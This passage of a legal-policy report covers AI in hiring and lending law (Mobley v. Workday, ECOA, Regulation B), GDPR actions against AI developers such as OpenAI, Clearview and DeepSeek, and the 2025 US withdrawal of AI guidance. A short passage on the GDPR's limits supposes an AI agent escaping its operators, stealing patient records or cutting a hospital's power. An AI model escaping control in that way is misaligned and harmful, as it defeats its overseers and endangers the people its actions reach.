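The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among the rejected applicants. It also agreed to adopt anti-discrimination policies and let the EEOC monitor its compliance for at least five years. The alleged rule only compared a date of birth with a cut-off, so although lawyers often call this the first AI hiring case, it raised none of the difficulties of a model that learns its own criteria.

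### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

The main test of those difficulties is a private lawsuit, which *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

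Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer, so the discrimination statutes did not apply to it. Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in July 2024 because Workday did not procure workers for employers, as KMK Law's *Outsourcing Hiring Won't Outsource Risk* explains. She accepted his other theory, that Workday was the employers' agent. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* notes that the definition of "employer" in Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA includes an agent.

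Lin held it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She relied heavily on how much the software allegedly decided by itself, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Under this reasoning, a company that sells a spreadsheet would not become an employer's agent just because the employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants. The EEOC had supported the agent theory in a brief. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

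The agent theory extends an old statute to a new kind of company, but only when an employer has handed over a hiring decision. The developer of a general-purpose language model that a vendor builds into its product would be harder to sue, because no employer has delegated anything directly to that developer.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which allows people in a similar position to join. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that the ADEA does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that two federal appeals courts had taken the same position, but the one hearing Mobley's case had rejected it in 2017. Workday contended that the 2017 decision no longer held after *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to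 agencies' interpretations of statutes. The age claim nevertheless continued. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing (2026) concluded that the March 2026 order on Workday's motion had changed little.

In a more substantial ruling on June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed even though some applicants and jobs were in other states. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026) reports that she found a sufficient connection to California in the applicants' allegation that Workday designed and controlled its tools from its headquarters there. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reported that she also kept a disability claim alleging that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. She dismissed a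 claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicant had added it without permission.

The dispute is now over whether millions of applicants can sue together. In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one trial can establish whether it discriminates. Workday opposed the request on November 10. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), it argued that customers configure the software differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has proved that the tools assessed most of the applications. Workday also wants Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, so that its members would have to sue individually.

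If Workday can prove that its customers make the decisions, it will weaken both the class action and the claim that it acted as their agent. Lin plans a hearing on the class in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. So far she has mostly decided whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the company denies that it does.

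In September 2025, following a presidential order that April, the EEOC stopped pursuing charges based only on disparate impact, which has made private plaintiffs more important. But an applicant who receives an automated rejection rarely learns which program assessed the application or how other applicants fared. Without an agency to demand the records, many people with a good claim may never discover it.

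### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles applicants to the specific reasons for an "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account or making its terms worse. Regulation B, the legislative rule that implements the Act, requires creditors to disclose the main factors they actually used. They may not just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

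Having to give a notice explaining their decisions may make lenders less inclined to discriminate, and the notice helps rejected applicants correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. The CFPB can send examiners into banks with more than $10 billion in assets even if it doesn't suspect a violation. Unlike the FTC under Section 5, it can seek a fine the first time a company breaks the law.

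Lenders can find it hard to give accurate reasons for a credit decision when they use a "black-box" model that combines hundreds of variables. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a guidance circular, concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model. Some lenders use separate software to estimate which inputs mattered most, but the circular cautioned that these estimates are approximate and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. A lender therefore needs to know whether it can explain a model before using it, although no agency has to approve the model first.

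A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the sample notices in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for adverse credit decisions. A lender may not choose the closest reason on the list if it is inaccurate. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful as an explanation. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, it would probably have to identify the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The lender need not explain why the factor counted against the customer, so the customer may not learn how it relates to repaying a loan.

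The CFPB withdrew the earlier circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, in May 2025, but ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give accurate reasons. States can also enforce this duty. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest reached a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that the company had not tested its automated lending models for disparate impact and had given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

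### Disparate impact in lending

Regulation B also recognised disparate impact from 1977 until 2026. The CFPB published a rule removing it that April, arguing that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and does not mention effects. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that the rule still covers neutral criteria that a lender intentionally uses as proxies to favour or disadvantage a group. If a model learns from its training data to give applicants lower scores for a postcode that predicts race, the rule would not cover the result unless someone intended it.

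The CFPB had more room to drop disparate impact under ECOA than the EEOC has under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, while under ECOA the theory rested on legislative history and decades of agency practice. Fair-lending groups sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. The parties will file arguments until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Two other organisations brought a second case in Massachusetts in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). After *Loper Bright*, neither court has to accept the CFPB's new reading. Judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after a statute passed and kept for decades, which should help the challengers.

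## Data protection authorities in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with personal data from the moment they collect it. European regulators can therefore often step in before an organisation makes a decision about someone, whereas American laws on hiring and lending apply once an employer or lender has made one. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and each member state has an independent authority to enforce it. Britain kept a similar law when it left the EU.

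### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. Almost anything an organisation does with such data counts as processing, including storing it or using it to train a model. The GDPR also covers companies with no European office, including AI developers, if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and consent is only one of the six in Article 6 of the GDPR (IlSoftware.it, *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso*, 2026). A developer that has copied text from millions of web pages cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in them for consent, so it will usually rely on "legitimate interests". The developer must identify a real interest, show that pursuing it requires the data, and check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.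 In October 2026 the member states' governments backed an amendment confirming that AI developers can use this basis, but they still have to negotiate it with the European Parliament.

Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refused loan usually would. An organisation may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for a lender to argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because an employee approved whatever the software recommended. In Europe, Derek Mobley's 1:50 a.m.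 rejection through Workday would raise an Article 22 question, which he could pursue without data on pass rates.

Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the authority first. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can forbid the processing. In all other cases, the organisation may go ahead without showing its assessment to anyone.

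### Orders, bans and fines

Article 58 of the GDPR allows the authorities to demand information, carry out audits and enter premises. They can warn a company that a planned use of data would probably break the law, order it to correct or delete data, and ban processing temporarily or permanently. They do not have to prove that anyone lost money. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, advised that an authority could order a developer to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed data.

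Article 83 of the GDPR sets the maximum fines. Breaking the basic principles, including the need for a lawful basis, can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €400 million. Failing to carry out an impact assessment carries a lower maximum of €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises most of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can take years.

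### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press. Ten days later it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, citing the breach and doubts about OpenAI's lawful basis, its privacy information and its lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users. On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and set conditions. The service returned later that month, after OpenAI added clearer notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age.

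The investigation continued for another year and a half. The Garante's decision is dated November 2, 2024, but it wasn't announced until December 20. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that day that the fine was €15 million. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a lawful basis, had failed to notify the regulator of the breach, and had not run an information campaign the regulator had ordered in 2023. It also found fault with the privacy policy and the age checks. It fined OpenAI and also ordered it to pay for six months of public information about ChatGPT on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

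OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the same court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did so on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that process data across borders. A company deals with the authority of the EU country where it has its main or only establishment, and that authority leads the case and consults the others. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no European establishment, so every national authority could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's EU establishment on February 15,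 2024. By then Italy's authority, the Garante, had opened formal proceedings, but it did not reach a decision for almost another nine months.

The Garante argued that it could keep jurisdiction over infringements that had ended by that date, and it had sent Ireland only those it regarded as continuing. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. The judge added that a court should not have to examine the substance of an infringement to decide who may investigate it. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

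Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish commission to take them over. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because a lead authority gets its power from a company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's conduct at launch came before its establishment in Ireland. Their best example is the unreported breach, since OpenAI's 72-hour deadline to notify it passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. If they are right, a foreign developer could launch without a European office and open one only when a fine was imminent, after which nobody could punish it for what it did at launch.

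The court voided the fine, the information campaign and OpenAI's guarantee, so OpenAI currently owes nothing. A single judge issued the ruling at first instance, and the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court when PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) appeared in June. No appeal seems to have been reported since. Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) published a commentary whose author had questioned the size of the fine but found the underlying violations hard to dispute.

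The temporary ban had much more effect than the fine. It changed how ChatGPT worked in Italy within a month, and the 2026 ruling did not undo those changes. The court accepted that any national authority may still take urgent provisional measures, even against a company whose lead authority is in another country.

### Replika, Clearview AI and DeepSeek

Besides OpenAI, the Garante has fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika. PPC Land's description of the OpenAI penalty as the only GDPR fine on a generative AI launch is therefore narrow. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children. Luka blocked access from Italy and later introduced age checks. In April 2025 the Garante fined it €5 million, partly because it had lacked a lawful basis for processing the data, and ordered further changes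 because the age checks were still inadequate.

Clearview AI has been much less cooperative. The American company copied billions of photographs of faces from the web to build a search engine that it sells to police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities also told it to stop collecting photographs of people in their countries and to delete those it had. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, since it has no office or customers in the EU. The French authority received no proof that the company had obeyed and charged it another €5.2 million in 2023. The Dutch authority said that Clearview had not changed its conduct after the earlier fines, and considered pursuing its directors personally. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked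 jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after sending the questions, the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data but did not fine it. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, though people could reportedly still use the chatbot through its website. Because DeepSeek has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities with parallel inquiries into it.

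The Garante had leverage over OpenAI and Luka because they wanted to keep their Italian users, whereas Clearview had no European business to lose. An authority can still issue an order against a company that has no staff, assets or customers within its reach, but it has no practical way to enforce it.

### Intervening before harm

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. The Irish Data Protection Commission said that it had not yet seen an impact assessment or received a detailed briefing, and Google postponed the launch by about a month while it answered questions and made changes. The GDPR does not require companies to get approval before launching a chatbot, but the commission's intervention had a similar effect during the delay.

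In May 2026, the Garante used its power to warn Myndoor, an Italian start-up whose software analyses employees' messages on Microsoft Teams and Slack for signs of stress. It warned that employers might be able to work out how particular employees were feeling, even from aggregated results, but it did not find a violation. Cyber Security 360's *ChatGPT Enterprise e IA generativa in azienda* describes the case.

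Probably the most important European privacy action on an AI model in 2026 came in November, when the Irish commission persuaded X to stop some of the training for its Grok models. In late October, X had begun training on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered about people other than its own users. Someone who sends holiday photographs to a friend who uses the agent, for instance, may never have dealt with X. The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных*, relaying an interview in Politico, quotes commissioner Dale Sunderland as saying that his office asked X to suspend the processing and X confirmed that it had. The commission was also in talks with another company that had similar plans but had not started.

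The commission only had to ask, but X had reason to take the request seriously. In 2024 the commission went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X gave in within days. A separate inquiry into Grok's use of such posts was still under way, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

These early interventions depend on an authority noticing in time. When it does not, the impact assessment is a weak safeguard, because the company writes it and decides whether the risk is high enough to need one. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI, another companion chatbot, €158,000 for several violations, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists a late impact assessment among them. In September 2024 Ireland opened an inquiry into whether Google had carried out the required assessment before training its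 PaLM 2 model. Two years later the inquiry was still open, according to 24 Канал's *Google оштрафували на 403 мільйони євро*, and Google had long since replaced the model.

Even so, the GDPR can be used both to prevent harm and to punish it afterwards. An authority can halt a training run before the model has injured anyone if the developer lacks a lawful basis for processing personal data. If European privacy regulators did nothing about AI-enabled weapons, a requirement to wait for victims would not explain their inaction.

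### Where the mandate stops

The GDPR applies only where someone processes personal data. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on virus genomes and papers reporting experiments, and the model can suggest mutations that help a virus spread. Virus genomes are not personal data, and the laboratory could remove the personal data in the papers, such as the scientists' names, without making the model less dangerous. A data protection authority could then neither ban the training nor require an impact assessment for it, though it could still supervise how the laboratory handled its customers' account details.

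A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because developers train it on text full of personal information. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the preamble mentions physical damage, so a lawyer could argue that the developer must assess whether the chatbot would help someone make a weapon. But the risk has to come from processing personal data, and the chatbot would learn about pathogens mostly from scientific text. An authority that banned the chatbot on this ground would probably lose in court.

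The authority might do better to challenge the training itself as unlawful. It could order the developer to erase the model, much as the FTC did with Everalbum's facial recognition algorithms. But the developer could then train a new model on data it was entitled to use, and that model might contain just as much information about weapons.

A finished model can also fall outside the GDPR if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. France's authority expects developers to analyse this risk whenever they train a model on personal data, according to DLA Piper (2026). The analysis covers how well a model protects the privacy of people in its training data, but not whether its answers could help to kill someone else.

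The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the Irish authority's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Its observations on the technology deal with transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, as one would expect from the authority's mandate. The EU addressed the most serious risks of general-purpose models in a separate law, the AI Act.

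The GDPR would apply to a loss of control over an AI system only if the incident happened to involve personal data. If an AI agent escaped its operators and copied a hospital's patient records, the hospital would normally have to report the breach within 72 hours, as it would after any other data theft. If the agent shut down the hospital's power supply but touched no records, the data protection authority would probably have no grounds to act.

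## The withdrawal of federal AI guidance and rules in 2025

In the first half of 2025, three US agencies withdrew documents on AI that they had issued under President Biden. President Trump also ordered the government to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, the usual way to challenge unintentionally biased software. Congress did not change the laws against discrimination, deception and securities fraud. Under the mandate explanation, new officials with the same statutes should behave much as their predecessors did. The new officials largely did so on deception but not on discrimination.

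The reversals continued into 2026, and some will be much easier to undo than others.

| Date | What happened | Procedure | What a later agency would need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The EEOC took down its AI documents | Removal from the website, with no vote or public comment | Publish them again |
| May 2025 | The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents | Published notice, with no public comment | Reissue them |
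| June 2025 | The SEC withdrew 14 proposed rules, one of them on predictive analytics | Published notice | Start again with a new proposal and public comment |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for bodies it funds | Final rule, with no public comment | Write a new rule |
| December 2025 | The FTC set aside its order against Rytr | Commission vote | Bring a new case |
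| April 2026 | The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B | Final rule after public comment | Write a new rule after public comment, unless a court strikes this one down first |

### The EEOC's documents and its lost quorum

When Trump took office, he made Andrea Lucas, a Republican commissioner, acting chair of the EEOC. Cooley's law firm alert *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists the documents the agency then removed from its website. They include its advice on hiring software and a December 2024 fact sheet warning that wearable devices that track workers' heart rate or brain activity could violate the ADA. The Labor Department also took down AI guidance. Cooley connects the EEOC's removal to Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's April order on disparate impact cannot have been the cause, because Cooley published its list on February 21, although Seyfarth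 places the removal after that order.

In late January Trump also dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Charlotte Burrows and Jocelyn Samuels, before their terms ended. That left the EEOC with two members, one short of a quorum. Lucas could still remove the AI documents because they were technical assistance, which the commissioners had never voted to adopt. She could not revoke the commission's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which made employers' use of AI a priority, or its 2024 guidance on harassment, because the commissioners had adopted both by vote.

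The Senate restored the EEOC's quorum in October 2025 by confirming Brittany Panuccio, and the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the harassment guidance in January 2026. DLA Piper's *EEOC rescinds harassment enforcement guidance* describes the step as expected once the agency had a quorum. The guidance had lasted a year longer than the AI documents because it was harder to withdraw. Burrows objected in the ABA Journal that the EEOC had not let the public comment on the decision. Her objection would be weaker for the AI documents, which the EEOC had published under her leadership without a formal comment period.

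Pauline Kim, a law professor, told TechTarget that the AI guidance had only explained how existing law applied. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Law360, however, that businesses rely on such advice when courts have not yet dealt with a question. An employer's liability for a biased tool stayed the same, as Workday found when the Mobley case continued, but employers trying to comply had less guidance to follow. National Law Review found that one EEOC page on AI and disability was still online, though its links to the detailed guidance no longer worked.

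### The CFPB's 67 documents

The CFPB withdrew its guidance on May 12, 2025, in a notice entitled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Most of the 67 documents had nothing to do with AI. They covered subjects such as overdraft fees and medical debt, and some dated from Trump's first term. Three bore directly on AI:

- Circular 2022-03, on explaining credit decisions made with complex algorithms
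- Circular 2023-03, on the sample forms for those explanations, which covers algorithms although its title does not mention them
- Circular 2024-06, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in employment

The 2024 circular applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to companies that compile scores on workers and sell those scores to employers. Under that reading, an employer generally needs a worker's permission to obtain a score and must show the worker the report before acting on it.

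Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, argued that much of the agency's guidance went beyond the statutes and imposed costs on companies without the procedure that a binding rule requires. He wanted to keep guidance only if it was necessary and reduced those costs. He also argued that the CFPB had no pressing need for guidance because it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law required. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because staff were still reviewing the documents.

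The complaint about overreach is weak for the two credit circulars, because Regulation B already required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for their decisions. That duty and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both survived the withdrawal. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring-software company, on much the same theory as the 2024 circular. They could sue without the circular, though a court might have found the agency's view persuasive.

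Vought defended the cuts partly by pointing out that the FTC, banking regulators and the states could enforce many of the same laws. But the notice withdrew a 2022 interpretation that set out the states' authority to enforce federal consumer finance law. The states kept this authority because it comes from a statute, the Dodd-Frank Act.

The CFPB also had less money for enforcement. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum that the agency can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The administration had tried to stop the funding altogether, but a federal judge ruled this unlawful and unconstitutional in September 2026. Two other judges had reached similar decisions, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026).

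### The SEC's proposal

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, had no AI rule to repeal in 2025. In July 2023 it had proposed a rule on technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, but it never adopted the rule. For example, a broker that earns money from each trade might have an app that learns which notifications make customers trade more often. The proposal would have required firms to identify such conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise them.

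The SEC announced on June 12, 2025 that it was withdrawing this proposal and 13 others. Its web page for the proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), is confusingly headed "Final Rule". According to Seward & Kissel, SEC chair Paul Atkins had told Congress earlier that month that the agency would allow more time for comment and consider the combined burden of its rules. Proskauer notes that few observers had expected the new commission to adopt the proposals.

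Brokers and advisers still had the same legal duties after the withdrawal, including those to put customers' interests first and not to deceive investors. In April 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed purchases when human workers were processing them by hand.

### The order against disparate impact

Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on April 23. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and required every agency to give low priority to enforcing it. The EEOC, the Justice Department, and the agencies that enforce credit and consumer law had 45 days to review their pending investigations and lawsuits. All agencies had 90 days to review existing court orders based on disparate-impact liability.

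The order cannot repeal a statute, and one of its clauses preserves the authority Congress has granted to agencies. The EEOC could therefore still have pursued a disparate-impact case under Title VII. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts rarely force an agency to bring a case, so the president could change enforcement without changing the law.

Trump mainly argued that disparate impact makes unequal outcomes almost impossible to defend, and that employers therefore protect themselves by considering race, which civil rights law forbids. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, says he misunderstands the law. The critics have a good answer under Title VII, because an employer with unequal pass rates can still win by justifying its test. The worry about employers' incentives is stronger, since a cautious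 employer may abandon a useful test just to avoid litigation.

The Justice Department had begun to retreat from disparate-impact enforcement before the order, dropping lawsuits in February 2025 over hiring tests for police officers and firefighters. That December it removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. The change could affect a police department that uses software to decide where to patrol. If the software sends officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods without anyone intending it, residents cannot sue in the Justice Department's place, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI.

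Title VII allows private lawsuits. According to Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*, an internal memo laid out the EEOC's plan to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025 and then give the people who had filed them letters allowing them to sue without the agency's help.

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote its June 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines because Lucas had asked in February whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The Justice Department announced that employers who used aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores would not violate Title VII merely because groups had different results. In October the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, which had advised employers to consider the offence, the time since it and the nature of the job.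 Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) describes the vote as the latest step in a retreat from disparate-impact enforcement.

Private plaintiffs can ask a court to reject the opinion. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for bias. An employer that stops testing may miss a problem that leads to a lawsuit, but continuing may create evidence against it.

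The changes to record-keeping could last longest. The EEOC plans to propose ending its requirement that employers keep data for comparing how applicants of different races and sexes fare. It also proposes to abolish the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Together, these changes could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data, according to National Law Review. A future EEOC could quickly republish its AI guidance, but it could not calculate past pass rates if employers had not kept the data.

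### The change to credit regulations

The CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B was a more formal change than the withdrawals of guidance. The agency proposed it in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, according to HousingWire, but the final rule differed little from the proposal. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. *Fair Housing Groups Sue CFPB to Block New Anti-Discrimination Lending Rule* (Kearns, 2026) reports that fair-housing groups fear lenders will be able to use targeted advertising to avoid some communities. The rule also restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

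The CFPB defended the rule as a return to the text of ECOA. The groups that sued in May reply that the phrase "on the basis of" covers effects, because the Supreme Court read similar language that way in the Duke Power case. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains that one plaintiff, SolasAI, sells software that looks for bias in lenders' AI models. SolasAI therefore has a commercial interest in the old rule as well as expertise. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association, which filed the second lawsuit in October, also argue that Vought lacked authority to issue the rule, according to Legal 500.

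Even if the challengers win, they may not recover much for harm done before the ruling. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* concludes that a victory might therefore restore disparate-impact liability only for future conduct. If a lender's model has been rejecting qualified applicants from one group since July 2026, those applicants might never receive compensation.

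### The Rytr order

The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive consumers, not of posting fake reviews itself. Rytr's tool could write detailed customer reviews from a few words of instruction, and the FTC's 2024 order barred the company from selling a service for generating reviews. The commission had split 3–2 over the case, with Andrew Ferguson, later its chairman, among the dissenters.

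In July 2025 the White House directed the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review earlier orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set aside the Rytr order on December 22. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act, and its consumer protection chief, Chris Mufarrige, objected to condemning a tool just because someone might misuse it. Supporters of the original order could reply that Rytr had sold a feature for writing reviews, and that some subscribers had used it to generate very large numbers of them.

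Rytr may now sell the feature again, but Section 5 has not changed, and an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 still prohibits businesses from writing or buying fake reviews, with fines for those who do so knowingly. The reversal matters more for what it suggests about developers' liability. *FTC v. Neovi*, the cheque-printing case, would still support an action against a developer whose model helped a stranger build a weapon, but this commission has shown it is reluctant to hold the maker of a tool with legitimate uses responsible for what its users do.

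### What states took on

Massachusetts announced its settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The settlement required the company to test its models for unfair effects and keep records of how it manages those models, obligations that a federal agency might have sought a few years earlier.

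California's rules on automated hiring took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that the state's discrimination law covers such systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. An employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, can be evidence in a lawsuit. These rules do much of what the EEOC's guidance did, but they are binding. New Jersey has adopted rules on disparate impact that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

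Much of this state action was not a response to the federal withdrawal, as the timing shows. California formally proposed its rules in May 2024, and Illinois passed its AI law that August. Massachusetts had probably been investigating Earnest for some time before May 2025. Two later steps look more like deliberate attempts to replace federal action. National Law Review reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance affirming that disparate impact remains enforceable. It also reports that Illinois will apply disparate impact to employment more broadly from June 2027.

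States can protect only the people and transactions their own laws cover, so a rejected applicant's chances now depend more on where they live. The administration may also try to stop the states. In his April 2025 order, Trump told the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate-impact laws, and that December he issued another order challenging state regulation of AI. Neither order can invalidate a state law by itself.

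### Enforcement before and after

The change is less clear in enforcement figures than in the documents. The EEOC filed 143 discrimination lawsuits of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, about 110 in 2024 and a little over 90 in 2025. The larger fall came before Trump returned to office, and few if any of these cases concerned AI. The agency seems never to have sued over the unintended bias of a machine-learning tool under either president, so it had no such cases to cut back. Its one well-known settlement over automated hiring, with iTutorGroup, involved an explicit age limit, and the 2025 order would still allow such a case.

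The CFPB dropped about twenty of its pending enforcement cases in 2025, most of them unrelated to discrimination or AI. In March it also asked a court to cancel its settlement with Townstone, a mortgage company it had accused of discouraging Black applicants, but the judge refused. The FTC, by contrast, was able to cancel the Rytr order itself because it had issued that order without going to court.

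The FTC continued to bring cases about false AI claims under its new leadership. By the end of August 2025, it had acted against Click Profit and Air AI as well as Workado.

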